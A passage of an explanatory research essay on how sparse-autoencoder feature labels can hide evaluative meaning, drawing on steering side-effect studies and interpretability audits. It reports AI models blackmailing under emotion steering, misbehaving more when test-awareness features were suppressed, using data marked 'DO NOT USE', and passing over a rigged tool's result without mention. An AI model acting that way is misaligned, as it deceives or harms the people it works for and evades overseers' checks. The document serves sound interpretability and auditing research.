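The same arithmetic is more worrying for behaviour. Steering at a strength of 0.5 with a feature that has a cosine of 0.1 with "desperate" gives a dose of 0.05, the dose that raised blackmail from 22% to 72%. That test put the model under extreme pressure, and the rest of the feature's vector could strengthen or weaken the effect. Still, a loading that barely changes preferences could matter a great deal when the model is close to misbehaving.

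### How well side effects can be predicted

The estimate assumes that effects grow in proportion to the dose and that the cosine gives the right dose. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on both in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They built steering directions for behaviours such as thoroughness and initiative in three open models, steered with those that worked, and had another language model score the output from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviours.

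Steering one behaviour often changed others. Between 33% and 50% of behaviour pairs showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007.

The first assumption held fairly well at steering strengths that left the text intact, where the effects were close to linear. The second did much worse. The cosine between two steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%. One reason is that a cosine is symmetric, but side effects often are not. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

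A feature's cosine similarity to the refusal direction, a common safety check, had no positive correlation with the feature's measured effect on refusals. A low cosine therefore does not guarantee that steering with the feature is safe.

Ong and colleagues got better predictions by estimating how a change travels through the model. From ordinary text without steering, they learned a matrix W that predicts the activation at a later layer from the one where the steering goes in. They also learned a direction r_j at the later layer that indicates how strongly behaviour j is present. The forecast for a steering direction d is then

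predicted effect on behaviour j = (Wd) · r_j

For the largest predicted effects, the forecast was correct about the direction 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less useful for predicting their size.

A researcher could adapt this to hidden loadings by using a decoder vector for d and learning r_j from valence ratings of ordinary text. Unlike a plain cosine, this would account for some of the later layers, and it would not require any steered text. The method has not yet been shown to work for SAE features.

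*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) studied 300 SAE features from each of four models. It measured whether steering with a feature had a consistent effect across contexts, and how many features in a later layer also changed. Statistics available before steering, such as how close a feature's decoder vector is to its neighbours, predicted both to some extent. Duan then used these statistics to select features that should steer cleanly. The selected features did better on both measures in GPT-2 small, but only on consistency in Pythia-70M and only on the number of later-layer features changed in Llama-3.1-8B. The benefit in Gemma-2-2B was partial.

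A feature that is clean in this sense can still be loaded. If a feature for airlines made every text about airlines more hostile and changed little else, it would look consistent and well contained.

*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that features with many close neighbours, meaning features with similar decoder vectors, generally needed less steering strength to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. This is probably because adding one feature also partly adds its neighbours. The study did not measure side effects, but if some of those neighbours are evaluative, part of a feature's apparent effect could come from their evaluative meaning.

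### Choosing another feature

The simplest response to a loading is to look for a different feature with the same topic. An SAE often has several related features, and the output test described earlier can show which of them changes the tone least.

Better labels would help find candidates. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features without a language model, using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange that users had tagged with topics such as "baseball". They matched each feature with the tag whose posts it picked out most accurately, discarded features with little effect on the output, and chose a steering strength for each of the rest. On AxBench, a steering benchmark, the selected features did nearly as well as a standard fine-tuning method, but worse than asking for the topic in the prompt.

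Neither the tags nor the benchmark would reveal a loading, because the tags name topics and AxBench scores an answer on its fluency, on whether it follows the instruction and on whether it includes the concept. A contemptuous answer about baseball could get full marks. But the same procedure could work with texts that have both a topic and a rating, such as product reviews with stars. A researcher could then look for features that pick out airline reviews whatever their star rating.

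Prompting may be the better choice if the user only wants the model to discuss a topic. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared steering methods on 11 kinds of side effect in two Gemma models, and none offered a better overall trade-off than prompting. But in preliminary tests from 2024, Anthropic found that prompts about abortion and immigration were about as prone to off-target effects as feature steering was.

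### Removing the valence component

A user who wants to keep the feature can subtract some or all of its valence:

d′ = d − k(d · v)v

Here k is the share to remove, from 0 to 1. This changes only the vector that goes into the model. Removing v from the residual stream itself would be much more drastic, because Radwan found that doing so also erased information about the text's tone.

Removing valence from a feature may damage the concept if valence is part of it. A feature for cruelty without its negativity, for example, might no longer represent cruelty. If the feature has a cosine of 0.1 with the valence direction, full removal takes away 1% of the vector's squared length, so most of the concept should survive. At a cosine of 0.6, it takes away 36%.

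*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) gives an extreme example from a speech model. Steering towards an angry voice often produced a happy one, because the two directions shared a large component. Removing all of that component lowered the rate of angry speech to 0.016, below the rate without steering. Removing half of it raised angry speech from 0.184 to 0.288 and cut happy speech from 0.334 to 0.162. The shared component made up about 80% or more of the angry vector's squared length, so a weakly loaded feature should lose far less from full removal. Still, the result is a good reason to try partial removal first.

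*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) describes a similar loss with personality traits. Making all the trait directions perpendicular to each other reduced their overlap but made steering much less effective.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, partly succeeded in making Llama 2 7B Chat less sycophantic without making it less warm. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which the model preferred the sycophantic or the warm answer.

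| Steering | Sycophantic | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Against sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Against sycophancy and towards warmth | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| The same, after separating the two directions | 51.5 | 42.0 |

Steering against sycophancy removed more than half of the model's warmth, and adding the ordinary warmth vector restored little of it. Ogasawara and colleagues then changed the coordinates so that each trait had its own axis, which recovered more warmth. A variant that set each trait to a chosen level reached a warmth score of 43.0, but neither method came near the original 61.5. The researchers think part of the model's warmth is inseparable from its sycophancy.

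Subtraction can also fail by leaving the side effect in place. Ong and colleagues cite earlier work in which perpendicular steering vectors still interfered with each other. The same could happen with the feature for every use of "cause", because its loading may arise only in later layers. The user should therefore repeat the output test with d′, checking both the tone and whether the topic still appears.

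A more flexible alternative comes from Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*. Their method fixes how closely the steered activation x must align with the chosen direction, then looks for the x that makes

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

as small as possible. Here h is the original activation, and the matrix Σ sets the cost of a change in each direction. They estimate Σ from the model's activity on ordinary text, but a user could add a term λvvᵀ to it, which would make changes in valence more expensive. A moderate λ would discourage them without forbidding them. Nguyen and colleagues did not try this with valence. They did find that their general measure of damage closely tracked lost accuracy in Qwen2.5-14B on six benchmarks, with correlations stronger than −0.9.

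### Lowering the strength, or accepting the loading

Lowering the steering strength reduces the valence and the concept by the same factor. This helps if the concept is still clear at a strength where the change in tone is negligible. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, side effects generally grew as steering became more effective, and some weak interventions even improved the model's performance on unrelated measures. A lower strength is not always safer, though, since steering with "angry" led to the most blackmail at a fairly low strength.

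A user may also decide to keep the loading. A little extra warmth could be welcome in a model that answers customers, as long as it doesn't lead the model to agree with false complaints. To check for such side effects, the user can run the same prompts with and without steering and compare how often the model agrees with a false claim, refuses a reasonable request or favours one of two equivalent options.

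Sofroniew and colleagues also suggest monitoring emotion vectors while a model is in use and sending outputs for review when "desperate" or "angry" becomes unusually active. For a steered model, the review threshold would have to account for how much of each emotion the steering adds. Otherwise the monitor could flag every answer.

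## What an unnoticed loading does when labels are used for auditing

An auditor relies on labels to decide which features to examine and what a finding means. Someone who steers with a loaded feature can at least look at how the model's writing changes, but an auditor often changes nothing and so has no such result to check. If a label leaves out a feature's evaluative meaning, the auditor may overlook a problem or report one that doesn't exist. Nobody seems to have measured how often either happens, but published audits show which steps depend on labels.

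### Searching labels and reading active features

The simplest way to audit with labels is to search them. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025), who work at the bank Barclays, typed phrases into Neuronpedia to find features relevant to lending. Searching for "credit risk related" returned labels such as "issues related to financial risk and assessment". Searching for "gender bias awareness" returned one feature for gender differences and discrimination, and another for discussions of bias, privilege and accountability.

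Other audits start from transcripts with worrying behaviour. Researchers then look for the important features active in them, a routine that Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes as usual but unwieldy. An SAE produces a separate set of active features for every token, so even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of activations, many of them about syntax or wording. Nobody can read the activating examples for all of these, so auditors may be tempted to skim the labels instead.

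Anthropic's researchers averaged the residual stream over a whole turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and trained an SAE on the averages. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9, and the assistant answered 95 instead of 88. The most active features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active turn-averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. Perhaps judgements about a whole message are easier to find at this scale, though calling an answer wrong isn't the same as blaming someone for it. A language-model judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. They were less useful for picking the right turn out of ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for the ordinary features.

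### Comparing two collections of text

An auditor may also want to know how a new model differs from an old one. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the outputs of different models through a single "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which of its SAE features were active in each document. They then ranked the features by

Δᵢ = (share of documents in A where feature i is active) − (share of documents in B where it is active)

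Because existing labels can be poor, the researchers relabelled the top 200 features. One language model condensed the new labels into at most ten hypotheses, and another checked every response for each hypothesised property. This method used between an eighth and a half as many tokens as having language models compare the texts directly. With it, the researchers found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. The method can also reveal differences in tone. For example, LLaVA-Next used sarcastic language 5 percentage points more often than Vicuna-7B, the model its developers started from.

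One of their tests comes close to the problem of labels that leave out evaluative meaning. They had a model answer the same questions in different tones, which changed the manner but not the subject. For the casual tone, the top feature's label mentioned casual slang. For the imaginative tone, it described groups gathering to share stories, which GPT-5 rated as unrelated to the real difference. The labels were usually close, with an average rating of 0.8 out of 1 across the tones. But an auditor who read only the label for the imaginative tone would have reported a change of subject.

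Checking the hypotheses doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a new customer-service model complains about airlines more often than the old one, and the feature with the largest difference is labeled "airlines". The hypothesis "mentions airlines more often" is true, so the judge confirms it and the auditor reports a harmless change of topic. If both models mention airlines equally often but the new one is harsher about them, a general airline feature has a Δ of zero. The auditor can then detect the change only if another feature responds to the harshness.

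### Hostility under a neutral label

A feature labelled "immigrants" may be active mainly on hostile comments about immigrants. A search for "hostility to immigrants" might not return it. Even if it appeared among fifty results, an auditor would probably open the ones whose labels mention hostility first, and might never reach it.

Some features have no label. Jiang and colleagues found labels for 61,521 of the 65,536 features in their SAE. They think the other 6% or so may lack labels because Goodfire, which supplied the SAE, had removed many harmful features. If so, the labels are least complete for harmful features, which are the ones an auditor searching for hostility wants to find.

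Tatsat and Shater's work contains a milder example of a neutral label with an unfavourable connection. They trained a decision tree to predict from feature activations whether a stock's price would rise or fall after a news headline. A feature labelled "financial terms" predicted falls, while features for market news and ticker symbols predicted rises. The association with falls could be an input-side loading, but it could also be a quirk of the headlines or of the tree, in which the meaning of one branch depends on the branches above it.

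An auditor can look for hostility without relying on a single label by checking which features are active on the same texts. In 5,000 internet comments from a collection called CivilComments, Jiang and colleagues found that features for offensive language tended to occur with features for race, gender and religion. A language model confirmed most of these broader connections. They measured co-occurrence by normalised pointwise mutual information, which divides the PMI used for word associations by its largest possible value:

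NPMI(a, b) = PMI(a, b) / −log₂ p(a and b)

Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is 1 if two features always occur together and 0 if they are unrelated. The search for surprising pairs was limited to those with an NPMI above about 0.6 and labels that were not similar.

That cutoff can be too strict for an audit. Suppose 200 of 5,000 comments mention immigrants, 400 are offensive, and 120 are both. Then 60% of the comments that mention immigrants are offensive, compared with 8% of all comments. The PMI is log₂ 7.5, or 2.9, and dividing by −log₂ 0.024, or 5.4, gives an NPMI of 0.54, which is too low for the pair to be listed.

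The method also needs two features to pair. If a single feature responds to the combination of immigrants and hostility, those comments may not activate a separate "offensive language" feature. Measuring the valence of the passages that activate each feature for a group, as in the corpus test, would avoid both difficulties.

### Condemnation under an alarming label

An auditor can also make the opposite error and flag a feature because its label names something bad, even though the feature is active when people condemn that thing. Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers, of which 20 encourage fraud and 300 warn against it. A feature labelled "fraud" is active on 90% of each group. An auditor who flags every answer where the feature is active gets 18 real cases and 270 warnings, so about 6% of the flags are right.

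Tatsat and Shater's loan experiment could be vulnerable to this. They wrote a few biased sentences about gender, marital status and ethnicity, and selected the features that were consistently active on them. For each new loan text, they then calculated a "bias ratio", the percentage of active features that were among those selected, and flagged texts above a threshold.

| Loan text, summarised | Bias ratio | Result |
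|---|---|---|
| Single mother with irregular income, so high risk | 0.405 | flagged |
| Men repay more responsibly than women | 0.395 | flagged |
| Denied because female entrepreneurs often default | 0.364 | flagged |
| Stable job and good credit score | 0.283 | approved |
| Assessed on income and debt | 0.250 | approved |

The ratio separates these five texts correctly. But even the sentence about income and debt scored 0.25, so many of the selected features must respond to something other than bias, perhaps to loan applications in general. None of the five texts objects to bias. A reviewer's note such as "We must not treat single mothers as high-risk" mentions the same group and the same judgement, and might well be flagged too. Comparing scores for biased sentences and objections to them would be an easy way to test this. The features from the "gender bias awareness" search could be even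 more prone to false alarms, since one of their labels refers to discussions of bias.

A feature with an alarming label can also have a favourable effect on the output. Tatsat and Shater amplified a "credit risk" feature while Gemma-2B rated statements about companies, and the number of very positive statements it rated correctly rose from 654 to 953. They treat this as a gain in accuracy, and errors on neutral statements did fall from 132 to 36. But a general push towards strong praise would also raise the number of very positive statements rated correctly. Ruling this out would require checking how many less positive statements also received the top rating.

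Labels about a model's own conduct can be just as ambiguous. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic automatically flagged training transcripts with unusually strong feature activations. In one, the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active on words like "dishonest". The model may have represented its own plan as wrong, or the feature may only respond to moral vocabulary, and the label fits both readings.

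### The odds for a list of fifty features

An auditor's shortlist often has dozens of features, so even a low rate of incomplete labels matters. If 3.6% of labels omit context, as one of the three DECODE experts' totals suggests, and the omissions are independent, the chance that a list of 50 features contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.036)⁵⁰ ≈ 84%

The expected number is 50 × 0.036, or 1.8. The chance of at least one is 53% at the lowest of the experts' rates, 1.5%, and 90% at the highest, 4.5%.

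These figures are only a rough measure of how much evaluative meaning the labels miss. The experts' category also covered missing topics and domains, the classifier behind the totals was unreliable, and a label that fits all its examples can still leave out their tone. A shortlist also isn't a random sample, because searching for "hostility" finds labels that already mention evaluation, while searching for the names of groups mostly finds labels that don't.

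Independence is doubtful too, because related features often have similar labels and may share the same omission. If each list contained either ten omissions or none, the average would still be 1.8 per list, but only 18% of lists would contain any. Most auditors would then have no omissions in their lists, but the rest would have a much bigger problem than the 84% figure suggests.

### Reading examples and testing behaviour

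Auditors can fairly reply that they seldom rely on labels alone. They also read activating examples, change features and test the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) shows how much these other checks help.

Anthropic wanted to know whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised it was being tested. The researchers suppressed ten SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream", along with four vectors built from pairs of prompts. In 100 scenarios that gave it an opportunity to misbehave, the model normally mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the vectors reduced these mentions, and suppressing some of them raised the rate of misbehaviour, to 8–9% at most. Suppressing ten random features reduced the mentions less and caused no misbehaviour.

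Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. The researchers also considered a less interesting explanation, that the vectors combined awareness of tests with ethical behaviour. They thought this less likely because the prompts did not refer to good or bad conduct, and visualisations of the features did not suggest that they encoded ethics. But this evidence is mostly about what activates the features, and a feature can have an output-side loading that its activating examples don't show.

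I might examine the "Fake or suspicious content" feature first, because its label already implies disapproval. Suppressing it could make a model less wary of bad requests as well as less aware of tests. In one scenario with the feature suppressed, the model trained a system on user data marked "DO NOT USE" while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Random features are a weak control for this possibility, since few of them relate to wariness. Features for suspicion in ordinary settings, such as spotting a bad second-hand car, would be a better control.

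Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5. In tests of deception and sycophancy, suppressing several of the vectors made the model behave worse, suppressing others made it behave better, and random vectors sometimes had effects of similar size. Because of these controls, the researchers drew a more cautious conclusion this time, that awareness of tests was unlikely to have a severe effect on those results. For the same audit, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts and rate the summaries for surprising or concerning behaviour. This review needed no feature labels, so an omission in a label could not affect it.

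Reading a feature's examples protects well against false alarms, because twenty passages that condemn fraud are easy to recognise. It helps much less with missed problems, since nobody reads the examples of a feature whose label looked irrelevant. Behavioural tests can reveal hostility regardless of the labels, but only towards the groups and in the situations the tests cover. They are also less reliable if the model behaves better when it detects a test.

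### Translating internal activity into text

Auditors may soon depend less on fixed labels. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks towards safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes problems harder to catch from the text alone. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that monitor a model's internal activity directly.

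One technique that translates this activity into text is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built from two language models. The first describes an activation h in words, and the second tries to rebuild h from the description. Training reduces the error

‖h − ĥ‖²

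where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The description isn't limited to a list of features, so it could mention a topic and an attitude together. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped explain why an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker, and the researchers then found training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

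The descriptions often contain false claims. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports Anthropic's finding that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across several tokens and confirm them by other methods.

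An alarming word in a description needs the same care as one in a label. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and the descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

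It is less clear whether the descriptions capture attitudes reliably. In the first stage of training, the describing model learns to imitate guesses written by Claude. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested whether an invented attitude in those guesses would survive further training. Claude worked a love of Carthage into its guesses for a small Qwen model. After 200 more steps of training, only 0.6% of the descriptions still mentioned Carthage, presumably because the mentions did not help rebuild the activations. This is encouraging because it suggests that training removes attitudes that aren't in the activations.

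Training might not lead a tool to mention attitudes that are present in the activations. If valence accounts for 1% of the variation in the activations, describing it perfectly can improve the reconstruction by about one percentage point at most. In a description limited to 150 tokens, other details could easily improve it more. Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that a description is true. In the Qwen experiments, a tool trained on deliberately false guesses explained 68% of the variation, nearly as much as the 70% for a normal one, although over 99% of its claims were implausible.

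### Checks for a limited budget

An auditor with little time should begin with checks that don't depend on labels and leave the expensive ones for features that matter to the conclusion. For a concern such as hostility to immigrants, a sensible order is:

1. Test the model's behaviour. Ask the same questions about several groups, change only the name of the group, and compare the valence of the answers.
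2. Search the labels for the concern and also for neutral names of the people and things involved, such as "immigrants", "borders" and "visas".
3. Rank the results by the valence of their activating passages and by the cosine of their decoder vectors with a valence direction. Software can do this for hundreds of features, including unlabelled ones.
4. Read about 20 passages for each of the highest-ranked features, from the full range of activation strengths, and some passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature.
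5. Write hostile, neutral and condemning versions of the same sentence for the features that still look suspicious.
6. Amplify and suppress the few features on which the conclusion depends, with unrelated features as controls.

The fourth step takes the most reading. Reading 20 passages for each of 50 features takes just over four hours at 15 seconds a passage. An auditor who has to stop before the fifth step can still report candidates, but shouldn't yet present them as evidence that the model is hostile.

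The audit report should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the search and see what it could have missed. The entries below are invented.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Model, layer and SAE | customer-service model, layer 20, 16,384 features |
| Source of the labels | a language model, from activating text; 6% of features unlabelled |
| Searches and results | "hostility to immigrants": 0; "immigrants": 11 |
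| Features examined | 11 ranked by valence, 4 read, 1 tested with new sentences |
| Feature cited | "immigrants": active on hostile comments (negative); effect on output not tested |
| Kind of text | news comments in English |
| Behavioural result | no clear difference across 40 sets of questions |

The entry for the cited feature uses the two-part label described earlier. Searches that found nothing also belong in the report, but they need careful wording. In this example, "no label mentions hostility to immigrants" is accurate, but "the model has no feature for hostility to immigrants" would be false.
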